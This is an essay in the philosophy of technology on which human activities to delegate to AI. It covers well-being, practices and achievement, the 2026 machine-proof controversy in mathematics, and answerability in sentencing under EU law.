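# Which human activities to hand to machines, and the values built into visions of the AI future

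## What it means to hand an activity to a machine

Which human activities to hand to machines is a question in ethics and the philosophy of technology. It concerns what people should go on doing themselves, and why, once machines can do it as well or better. For a long time the question was narrow in scope, because machines took over weaving, lifting and arithmetic but left arguing, writing and planning to people. Now the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude draft letters, summarise evidence and plan journeys, and companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.

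There are several possible reasons for people to keep doing an activity themselves. A person may get something from doing it that the finished product doesn't supply, as someone does who walks when they could have taken the bus. Other people may have a claim to human attention or judgement. Skills fade when nobody uses them, and people who have handed over enough decisions may find it hard to take them back. There are also strong reasons to use a machine, since doing things by hand takes time and money, and people make mistakes that machines would avoid.

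How much it matters who does an activity depends partly on what well-being is. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises theories that equate well-being with an end state such as pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. He points out that a government could in principle produce such a state in wholly passive people by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He holds instead that successful engagement with valuable pursuits is central to a good life, so it matters who does an activity as well as how it turns out. The drug example is good evidence that a wholly passive life is not a good one. It helps much less in deciding whether to hand over a particular activity, because someone who no longer fills in forms may have more time for valuable pursuits.

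### Can, will and should

Discussions of the subject often confuse three questions: whether machines can do something, whether people will use them for it, and whether people should. Tests of the machines can answer the first. The second requires a prediction, and the answer depends on prices, habits, competition and law. The third is a value judgement that tests and forecasts cannot settle. Enthusiasts assume that people will use machines for whatever machines can do, and dismiss the question of whether they should. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they argue that machines will never manage some task and conclude that people will keep doing it.

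Events in mathematics in 2026 show how separate these questions have become. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter of protest. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that a flood of machine-made results could damage the understanding that the problems were meant to produce. Their argument did not depend on machines being unable to do anything. OpenAI's own paper was an example of what concerned them, as it ran to 166 pages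 and contained little of the explanation that mathematicians typically provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

Other mathematicians accepted the same facts about the machines but drew different conclusions because they disagreed about what mathematics is for, and a better model would not end that disagreement. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed that people learn a great deal from thinking about a problem whether or not they solve it. He declined to sign because many mathematicians, including him, care first about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before.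 The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

Ordinary users also want machines to do less than they might be able to. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of various everyday and work tasks they would like an AI agent to do. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and none in 16.0%. For mental health and emotional support, the share choosing none rose to 31.8%. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that a more capable agent need not lead people to want more automation. That is probably right for some tasks, but the survey supports it only weakly, because respondents judged hypothetical scenarios without using a working agent. Trust in the agent also predicted their answers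 far better than worry about a less fulfilling life. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.47 points more desired automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point of worry with 0.08 points less. Some of the reluctance may therefore fade as people come to trust the machines.

People also use machines for tasks the machines cannot yet do well. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, an academic recalls that lawyers filed briefs citing cases that did not exist. The writer had long taken comfort in the idea that AI would execute and humans would imagine, but lost that comfort when a chatbot produced a competent policy memo on a shortage of home care, then a set of unconventional alternatives to it, and finally a comedy routine, based on one of the writer's manuscripts, that the writer found funny. This is only one person's impression, but it shows a weakness in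 defending human work by pointing to what machines lack. That defence fails when the machines improve, so a lasting reason to keep work human has to hold even if a machine does the job well.

None of this makes adoption inevitable. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the medallists as writing that the effect on their field would depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control". It is harder to say whether those humans are free to decide against adoption when their competitors are going ahead.

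### Agency, delegation, execution and authority

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose among options and act on the choice, and also the exercise of that capacity. Octet Collaborative's *Agency, Vocation, and AI*, a Christian essay, distinguishes agency from power, the capacity to bring about the outcomes people desire. If people want only power, the essay argues, it is hard to see why they should not delegate everything to a machine that is faster and makes fewer errors. The essay defines agency as the free exercise of human capabilities towards human ends, both set by God. On this definition, nobody can exercise agency by delegating.

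The contrast with power is useful to readers who do not share the theology. The conclusion about delegation is too strong. A woman who designs a house and hires a builder has formed an aim, made choices and acted on them, and it would be odd to say that she exercised no agency because she laid no bricks. Delegating is itself a choice. The trouble, where there is any, comes from what she has left to choose afterwards and whether she is still able to choose it. (The "agent" in "AI agent" is a term of the software trade. It describes a program that plans and acts, and it leaves open whether the program has aims of its own.)

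Delegation is letting another person or a machine carry out an activity, or decide within it, on one's behalf. It differs from using a tool and from taking advice, and a holiday can supply an example of each:

- A traveller who looks up trains in an online timetable uses a tool. She compares the connections and picks one herself.
- If she asks a chatbot for an itinerary, she takes advice. The program has put together a set of choices, but nothing happens until she accepts them.
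- If she tells an AI agent to book the trip, she delegates. The agent picks the hotel and pays for it, and she may learn which one it is from the receipt.

The line between taking a program's advice and delegating to it is blurry. A traveller who accepts every itinerary without reading it has largely delegated the planning, even though the program is the same.

The distinction matters for a common reply to worries about AI, that people have worried about new tools since Socrates complained about writing and have mostly been wrong. The Hindustan Times article makes this reply, citing ball-point pens and electronic calculators. A pen speeds up writing but leaves every word to the writer, so its harmless record is weak evidence that a program that writes the letter will be harmless too. The calculator supports the reply better, because it took over long division entirely and few people want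 to go back to doing it by hand.

In delegation, it helps to separate execution, which is doing the work of an activity, from authority, which is having the final say over its aims and results. Wheeler and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between how much of a task the AI performs and whether consequential actions stay subject to human approval, review or override. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate times for an appointment but to ask before confirming any. That person would hand over execution but keep authority. In the equally familiar opposite case, a courier rides wherever an app sends him, doing all the physical work with no say in the route. Counting the tasks that people still perform would not capture his loss of authority. There are many degrees between keeping both execution and authority and giving up both.

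### From Aristotle's shuttles to the Council on AI Ethics

People imagined that machines might remove the need for human work long before such machines existed. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. The passage is part of his account of slavery, in which he treats the slave as a living tool, so he meant it more to explain why masters needed slaves than to express a hope.

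Aristotle goes on to distinguish a shuttle, which produces cloth, from a coat or a bed, which yields only its own use. He took this to reflect a difference in kind between production and action, and he held that life is action. A loom that runs itself can make the cloth, but that leaves open what the people who once made it will do instead. The distinction also makes the lyre a poor parallel to the loom, since many people who pick up a lyre want to play it and would gain nothing from one that played itself.

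Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up the subject once automatic machines existed. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that when a machine works too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that he suspected some admirers of machines wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by placing it on a device. He advised leaving to human beings what belongs to them and giving computers what belongs to computers, which is sound but leaves open which activities belong to each. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, later named some decisions that he thought computers should never make.

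In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced a nineteen-member Council on AI Ethics, modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics that Leon Kass first chaired under George W. Bush. Brian J. A. Boyd wrote the founding essay, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), with contributions from Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. Boyd writes that most ethics committees begin by asking what to do about AI, and so they deal with lost jobs, bias, and the trade-off between speed and safety. He thinks those concerns are vital but wants another question answered first: "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?"

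There is a good case for that order, because nobody can say whether a student loses anything by having a chatbot write her essay unless they have some idea of what the essay was supposed to do for her. But people disagree about who they hope to become, and they still have to make rules together. Boyd grants that in a pluralistic society the "we" will take many forms, and he promises a set of ways for people to understand themselves and their goals rather than a single set of right answers. The Council does not start from a neutral position, however. In The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist who commented on a draft of the essay, lists five presuppositions that its members share, including opposition to "expressly transhuman or posthuman ideologies". That rules out the hope of becoming something other than human before the discussion begins,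 and although this may be the right result, it needs defending.

### Five test cases, and why visions of the future belong here

General claims about human activity are easy to make and hard to check, and a few particular activities help to keep them honest:

- **Filing a tax return.** Nearly everyone wants a correct return on time and would gladly skip the filing.
- **Proving a theorem.** A proof establishes that a statement is true, and the work of finding it may teach somebody why.
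- **Writing a eulogy.** Mourners want good words, and they also want them from someone who knew the dead person.
- **Sentencing an offender.** A judge uses public power against a person who is entitled to ask for reasons.
- **Choosing a career.** Several options may be equally reasonable, and the chooser has to live as the person the choice helps to make.

The importance of an activity does not determine whether it matters who performs it. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, so patients have little reason to care whether a doctor or a machine makes the diagnosis. If so, a diagnosis is more like a tax return than a criminal sentence, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

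Visions of the future raise the same question on a larger scale. A vision is a public account of a desirable long-run future with advanced AI, meant as a goal to work towards. Anyone who writes one takes a position on which activities people can give up without loss, even if they don't describe how people would spend their days. If machines do nearly all the paid work and everyone receives an income, the future looks good provided that work was mainly a way of getting money. Tasioulas doubts this, and argues that a basic income, which people receive passively, would hardly make up for lost work unless art, friendship, play or religion could replace the fulfilment that work had given them.

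Even the vocabulary of such accounts can imply a judgment about which human activities matter. Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" AI "implicitly erases what’s most important about being human". Calling a machine superhuman requires first choosing which human abilities to measure it against, and a list limited to speed and problem-solving leaves out much of what people do all day. Two readers can therefore agree on every forecast in a vision of the future and still disagree about whether they would want to live in it.

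## Activities whose value lies partly in doing them

One argument for keeping an activity in human hands applies even when a machine does it better. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some activities are valuable partly because the person does them herself.
2. Someone who delegates an activity no longer does it.
3. So a person who delegates an activity of this kind loses something of value, even if the machine's product is better than hers.

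The loss from delegating an activity may be tiny, and better results or free time may outweigh it. A surgeon who loves operating should let a robot operate if it saves more patients than she does. Someone who delegates a whole activity no longer does it, almost by definition, so most of the disagreement is about whether doing something has value of its own, and for which activities.

### Nozick, MacIntyre and Bradford on doing things oneself

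In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined an "experience machine", a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while inside she believes they are really happening. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and gave three reasons. They want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

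Refusing the experience machine doesn't show much about whether people value doing things themselves, because the machine takes away so much else. Someone might refuse only because the friend in the tank isn't real and the novel doesn't exist, and still be happy to have a machine write a real novel for her. Nozick went on to imagine machines that would make up for what the tank lacks. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. With the result machine, the novel exists and real readers enjoy it, and the machine's owner misses out only on writing it. Nozick still objected, and what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

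AI agents have much more in common with the result machine than with the tank. But Nozick's result machine gives its owner only the results she would have produced, while an agent may give her better ones, which is a reason to use it that he did not consider. She can also use an agent for some things and not others. When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he allowed that a limited spell in it might be pleasant or even useful, but objected to spending the rest of one's life there. A person could likewise refuse to let a result machine live her life and still let it do her laundry. Nozick's few sentences on the result machine support the intuition that a life without any doing would lack something important, but they offer little help in choosing which things to do.

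In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with standards of excellence that partly define it. Chess, football, farming and architecture are practices, but tic-tac-toe, throwing a ball skilfully, planting turnips and bricklaying are not. People who try to meet the standards of a practice gain its internal goods, which are benefits they can get only by taking part in it or in something very like it. Money and fame are external goods, because there are many other ways to get them. MacIntyre's example is a child who is bribed with sweets to play chess. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has no reason not to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she wants what chess itself has to offer, she defeats only herself by cheating. Letting a chess program choose her moves would have the same effect, because she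 could win the sweets but would not gain the internal goods of chess.

The American philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that doing something difficult is good for the person who does it because it exercises the will. Doing it competently also exercises reason, and she counts both among the fundamental human capacities. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that leads to a product, which need not be worth anything itself. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that being on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, yet climbing there is an achievement, unlike arriving by helicopter. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Flukes don't count as achievements because they lack competence. Her example in *Failure* is a man who has never played golf and swings while facing the wrong way, but whose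 ball goes in the hole because a bird catches it and drops it there. Even a failed attempt can be an achievement, although she adds in *Failure* that reaching one's goal has further value.

If Bradford is right, a machine that does something easily does not lessen the achievement of a person who does it unaided, just as the helicopter did not make Everest easier to climb. Her account has awkward results, though. A pianist who has practised a piece until she can play it without effort seems to achieve less by playing it than a beginner who struggles through. Washing clothes with a washboard also counts as an achievement. Bradford accepts this, and replies that people usually have more valuable achievements to spend the time on. MacIntyre's account would probably exclude the washboard, since nobody has built up standards of excellence for using one.

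So the premise that some activities are valuable partly in the doing is well supported. Quite different theories share it, and it fits people's hobbies. Bradford notes, for example, that people bake bread when they could easily buy better bread. But the theories differ on which activities these are, and anyone deciding what to delegate needs to know that.

### The hidden-output test

Big Think quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm as arguing that AI threatens meaning if it takes over the activities people find meaningful, and adds to it if it takes over the meaningless ones. This is true, but it helps only those who can already tell the two apart. A 2026 essay, *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, proposes a way to do so. Its author starts from MacIntyre's practices and divides their standards of excellence into two kinds:

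- **Determinate standards** are ones that a piece of work either meets, in one specific way, or fails to meet. Citation format, spelling and the arithmetic of a structural load are examples.
- **Indeterminate standards** can be met in countless ways. They include the quality of an argument, a writer's voice, good strategy in football and beauty in music.

The essay proposes that machines may meet the determinate standards and people should meet the indeterminate ones, because indeterminate standards call for practical reasoning. A midfielder with three teammates to pass to has to weigh the options, while someone formatting a citation only has to follow the one correct format. The essay therefore classes a citation manager as "tool AI", which does no harm to the practice of writing, and a chatbot that works out a writer's argument as "substitutive AI".

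The author suggests a thought experiment, the hidden-output test, to check which side of the line a piece of work falls on. An interviewer hides the work as soon as it is finished. For each indeterminate standard, the interviewer then asks the person what she was thinking when she tried to meet it, and how that shows in the result. She has to answer from memory, because if she could see the work she might invent reasons afterwards. Her attempt need not have succeeded. A student who pasted her professor's question into a chatbot would have nothing to say about why the second section comes before the third. The author calls the test a heuristic, since nobody remembers every choice they made.

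The essay treats internal goods as psychological rewards, but MacIntyre's internal goods also include the excellence of the work itself and what it adds to the practice for everyone in it. The difference matters because Nozick's experience machine could supply psychological rewards. If the satisfaction of having argued well were the whole point of arguing, using a machine to produce that satisfaction would be just as good as arguing.

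Editing is a hard case for the criterion. The author applies it only to first drafts, arguing that someone who revises a machine's draft is responding to choices the machine has already made. That seems right for a person who changes a few adjectives. But suppose a historian spends a month working out why a strike failed, has a chatbot turn her notes into prose, and then rewrites the prose. She could talk for an hour about the argument, even though the machine wrote the first draft, but she might have little to say about the rhythm of the sentences. The hidden-output test works better for her case than the first-draft rule, as long as the interviewer judges each standard separately instead of passing or failing the work as a whole.

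Photography makes the line between generating and evaluating look blurry. A camera records thousands of details that a painter would have to decide, but the photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, and she can explain both choices. But many photographers take hundreds of frames and make the decisive choice later, when they look through them. If that choice is part of the photographer's art, it is hard to say that someone who generates a hundred images from a prompt and picks one has done nothing. The photographer did more, since she had to be there and notice something worth photographing, but that is a difference of degree, and the essay's argument depends on a difference in kind.

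The criterion also creates a problem for people who love exactness. A dovetail joint either fits or it doesn't, so by this criterion a machine may cut it, even though a joiner may care about the fit more than anything else in the piece. Mental arithmetic suggests a partial defence. The product of 48 and 25 has only one correct value, but there are many ways to reach it, and someone who sees that it equals 12 times 100 has made a choice and may enjoy it. The method can therefore involve practical reasoning even when the result doesn't. This defence doesn't cover memorising a Shakespeare sonnet, which Bradford lists as an achievement, because the person memorising it has no choice about any of the words. The author defers the question of what to say when activities with determinate standards also give people meaning.

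The test also fails in the other direction. People can word an email cancelling a gym membership in countless ways, but hardly anyone loses anything by letting a chatbot write it. The author could reply that cancelling a gym membership isn't a practice. That is fair, but it relies on MacIntyre's idea of a practice to sort many of the cases, which leaves fewer for the new criterion to decide. A jazz pianist does take part in a practice and makes choices all the time, but she may be unable to say why she played a particular phrase. She would fail the test even though she played the solo herself. The test is most useful to someone who wants to know whether she wrote her own essay, and it should not settle the matter for every art.

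### The tax return and the theorem

The argument clearly favors handing tax returns to machines. Filling one in can be very difficult, so Bradford would have to count it as a small achievement, but as she wrote of the washboard, nearly everyone has better achievements to pursue. Tax accountancy may be a practice in MacIntyre's sense, but most taxpayers don't take part in it and don't want to. Most of the standards are determinate, and a result machine that handled taxes would leave its owner to live the rest of her life herself. A few people enjoy doing their own returns and so have a reason to continue. Everyone else would lose almost nothing, and the hours saved would outweigh that loss.

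Proofs are judged by both determinate and indeterminate standards. One determinate standard is that each step must follow from what came before. Computers can check this once someone has translated the proof into Lean, a programming language built for the purpose. The indeterminate standards include whether the proof explains why the theorem is true and whether its methods help with other problems. Anyone who thinks it matters that people prove theorems has to say which of these standards they care about.

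The American geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand cases, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He thought people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. He compared this with beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find they have no use for the list.

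Mathematicians have quoted Thurston a great deal in 2026, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget he wrote his essay to defend his work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics in print and used one of Thurston's own results as an example, saying that he never fully published the proof. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that understanding comes on many levels, and that such a powerful mathematician should be careful about generalising from what satisfied him. This is a good point, since a less gifted reader may need every written step to understand anything. But it concerns how people come to understand a theorem, and gives no reason to be content with a proof that nobody understands.

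OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem may be such a proof, at least for now. The paper came with 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd (2026) wrote about them in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Checking by computer did not remove the need for human readers. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

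Machines had helped with famous proofs before, and Gamburd ranks these proofs by how much of them a human mind has followed. In the proof of the four-colour theorem, and in Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, people devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge did the same in their machine-assisted work on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to his colleague Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, so he would easily pass the hidden-output test. Nobody could pass it for OpenAI's proof, because the machine also assembled the strategy. Gamburd thinks the turning point comes when no human understands why a theorem is true, however much the machine did before that. He expects machines to produce proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because their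 training rewards them for satisfying the proof checker but not for being readable. He is probably right about the incentive, but AI companies could change it by also rewarding clear explanations.

Thurston's view is a weaker defence of human theorem-proving than it may seem. People cannot hand their own understanding over to a machine, because a machine's grasp of a proof does not pass to its user. But they can understand a theorem without having proved it, as students of Euclid do. If human understanding is the aim, people have to keep studying proofs, explaining them and looking for better ones, but whether they also have to be the first to find them remains an open question. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) similarly describes machine-made proofs and counterexamples as neither good nor bad in themselves, and leaves it to mathematicians to turn them into shared understanding. Mathematicians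 already do this with each other's results. As *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) notes, they routinely look for new proofs of theorems they know to be true, which would be pointless if a proof served only to show that a theorem is true.

There are two reasons to doubt that this division of labour will work well. The first is that mathematicians learn a great deal from trying to prove something, as Gowers grants, and a person who only reads finished proofs would miss much of it. The second is that machines can now produce proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Before that, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reported that websites collecting open problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs.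 Many of the proofs had no volunteer expert to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.

A mathematician trying to prove a theorem may also lose something if a machine proves it first, whereas a taxpayer who hands over her return loses nothing comparable. On Bradford's account, a mathematician who works competently on a hard problem for ten years and fails has still achieved something. If a machine solves the problem in the eighth year, she keeps what she has done and can still find her own proof, but she can no longer be the one who settled the question.

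### Whether hobbies would be enough

Perhaps none of this matters much, because people can go on doing what they love after machines have overtaken them. Chess is the usual example. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The Week's *Proof* summarises an article in which the writer Dana Mackenzie argues that chess is now more popular than ever, although some players predicted that computers would make it obsolete. He says the internet brought millions of people to the game and made stars of its grandmasters, and he expects mathematics to survive too. A guide for students, *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), goes further and says it is impossible for machines to take over all of mathematics, just as they could not take over all speaking or dancing while there are still people.

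The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, by contrast, eventually retired after losing a match in 2016 by four games to one to AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* quotes what he told The New York Times in 2024: "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired." He could still have played the same game against the same human opponents. But for him at least, part of the value of Go had depended on something that AlphaGo took away, perhaps the belief that the best human players were exploring the limits of the game.

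One champion's retirement is poor evidence about Go players in general, just as the popularity of chess says little about how its best players felt in 1997. Taken together, though, the cases suggest that a practice can flourish after machines overtake people while some of those most devoted to it lose what they cared about. Chess also has an advantage that mathematics lacks. Each game starts afresh, and the organisers of a tournament can ban computers, so two people can still have a contest that neither has already lost to a machine. An open problem can be solved for the first time only once. Mathematicians could agree not to look up the machine's answer, as people do with crosswords, but they would be giving up the hope of finding out something that nobody knew. (Whether games could fill whole lives in a world without need is a larger matter.)

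Turning a profession into a hobby changes it in other ways. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) argues that the claim that people who lose their work to machines can find the same goods elsewhere, and often better ones, ignores how thick and embedded meaning is in their lives. For example, a mathematics teacher who has built friendships, habits and a sense of being useful around her work over thirty years could not replace them with an equally good pastime. Scripter's earlier *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that activities through which people transform themselves set a hard limit on what AI can take over. Both claims can be true, since a machine can't learn the violin for anyone, but a violinist who loses her orchestra still loses a great deal.

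So the reply that people can keep these activities as hobbies answers the fear that machines will leave people with nothing worth doing. It only partly answers the argument that some of an activity's value lies in doing it. An amateur keeps the difficulty and many of the internal goods, but may lose the discoveries, the usefulness to others and the company of people who do the same thing all day.

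### Whether the value moves to higher-level choices

Another objection is that people who delegate an activity move on to higher-level work. An architect who no longer draws every line by hand still designs the building, and may design it better. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes this case for mathematics. If machines took over parts of proving, mathematicians would become more like other scientists, who leave much of the technical work to machines and look for the ideas that guide it.

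The objection has some support from psychology. *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discusses experiments on how people describe their own actions. When both higher-level and lower-level descriptions are available, people tend to prefer the higher one and fall back on the lower one when the higher one breaks down. A writer checking proofs would rather think of herself as giving the text a last polish than as hunting for stray commas. If so, she may hardly miss hunting for commas if a machine did it. However, the findings concern how people see what they are doing, and a person can be wrong about what she gets out of the details.

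The objection succeeds for many activities. Few writers regret handing over their citations, and on Bradford's account directing a large project is an achievement in its own right if it takes effort and competence. But the higher-level activity is often a different activity, with different internal goods. A violinist who becomes a conductor may be glad of the change, but conducting doesn't give her what playing did. The higher-level choices may also depend on the lower-level work. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the mathematician Peter Scholze compares mathematical ideas to children, who have to be nurtured over years. He works on his own ideas without AI. If he is right, a mathematician who skips the slow work may have few ideas with which to direct the machine, even if she keeps her skills.

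There may not be much left for people to do at the higher level, either. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, and according to The Indian Express, a single agent produced nearly all of the results in response to a single prompt. Someone had to use judgement to choose the problems, but the machine made nearly all the later decisions, including those a mathematician would have found interesting, and next year's machine may be better at choosing problems too. A field that needs thousands of people to prove its theorems may need far fewer to decide what is worth proving. The people it no longer needs will find little comfort in knowing that the value has moved to choices somebody else makes.

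## Decisions and care that people are owed from other people

A mathematician or a violinist who hands her work to a machine loses something herself. Other activities may need to stay human for the sake of the people they affect, such as defendants, patients or mourners. Even if a judge would be glad to stop sentencing people, that would not settle whether a machine should be allowed to do it.

Weizenbaum came to this subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who lets the client do most of the talking. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and rephrased it as a question. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), some colleagues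 who should have known better asked for privacy while they told the program their secrets, and psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients.

Weizenbaum responded with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, a computation somebody can program, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion and other things that don't reduce to calculation. He was happy for an automatic pilot to keep an aeroplane on course. He also thought engineers could build a system to interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles, but he questioned whether anyone should use it. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

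But the distinction between deciding and choosing doesn't explain why nobody should accept a machine's judgement. It describes how the machine reaches its answer, and a patient may care more about getting better. Weizenbaum's tests for forbidden projects don't help much either. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes reports two of them and finds them weaker than Weizenbaum's case for putting any moral limits on science. One rules out projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, and the other those with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Weizenbaum's example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which now lets people who can't type write letters on their phones.

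His writings also contain more promising reasons. One is answerability, which means that someone must be able to justify a judgement and bear responsibility for it. Another is recognition, which means being judged or cared for by someone who knows what it is to be in that position. His objection to programs that feign sympathy suggests a third, sincerity, since an apology or a eulogy is worth little unless the speaker means it. Each reason supports a different rule about what machines may do.

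### Answerability and the sentencing judge

Suppose a court sentences a burglar to four years in prison, and he asks why it wasn't three. The judge can explain her decision, and an appeal court can rule that she was wrong. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that "no human is any longer responsible" for a computer's answer, which leaves people no basis for challenging it.

Answering for a criminal sentence involves giving reasons and taking responsibility, and machines may be able to give the reasons. Around 1977, *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* described a hypothetical computer programmed with all the relevant constitutions, statutes and judicial decisions. A present-day language model can write fluent sentencing remarks. Tasioulas doubts that a system which reasons so differently from a person could give an explanation that a defendant can grasp as a reason for imprisoning him. This objection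 is serious for a program that outputs only a risk score. It is weaker for one that writes out its reasons, although those may not be what actually produced the sentence. The same may be true of a judge's stated reasons, but a court can at least question her about them.

Responsibility is harder to replace, because a machine can't lose its job or its good name. Somebody can still answer for a machine, as the police do for a speed camera, and a justice minister could answer for a sentencing program. But she would be answering for its general record, and the burglar asked about his own four years. What he needs is a person who can look at his case and has the authority to change the result. That person need not have worked out the sentence herself, so answerability is a reason to keep authority in human hands and says much less about execution. (It also requires more than a signature on whatever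 the program proposes.)

It is unclear whether a more accurate and less biased machine would change this, because accuracy is hard even to define here. Later events can show whether a program correctly forecast that someone would reoffend, but they can't show that four years was the right punishment for a burglary. Tasioulas makes a similar point about *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that recommends algorithms to reduce unwanted variation in human judgement. He objects that the book treats bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and neglects the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants. Where several values conflict, there may be a range of reasonable decisions, and some of the variation between judges may fall within it.

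Bias is different, because no reasonable range of sentences includes an extra year for the colour of someone's skin. If a program is less biased than the judges, defendants have a strong claim that the court should use it. A judge can still answer for the sentence, as long as she can depart from the program's proposal and has to explain why when she does.

Answerability can't be all that matters, however. In England and the United States, jurors convict people of serious crimes without giving reasons, and nobody can make them justify the verdict afterwards. People who accept jury trials must value something else about them, plausibly that jurors are fellow citizens who could one day be on trial themselves.

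### What European law requires

European Union law mostly protects answerability. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

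Criminal justice comes under a separate EU directive from 2016. It obliges member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. So EU law does not completely rule out sentencing by machine, but a country that wanted it would have to pass a law authorising it and give defendants that right.

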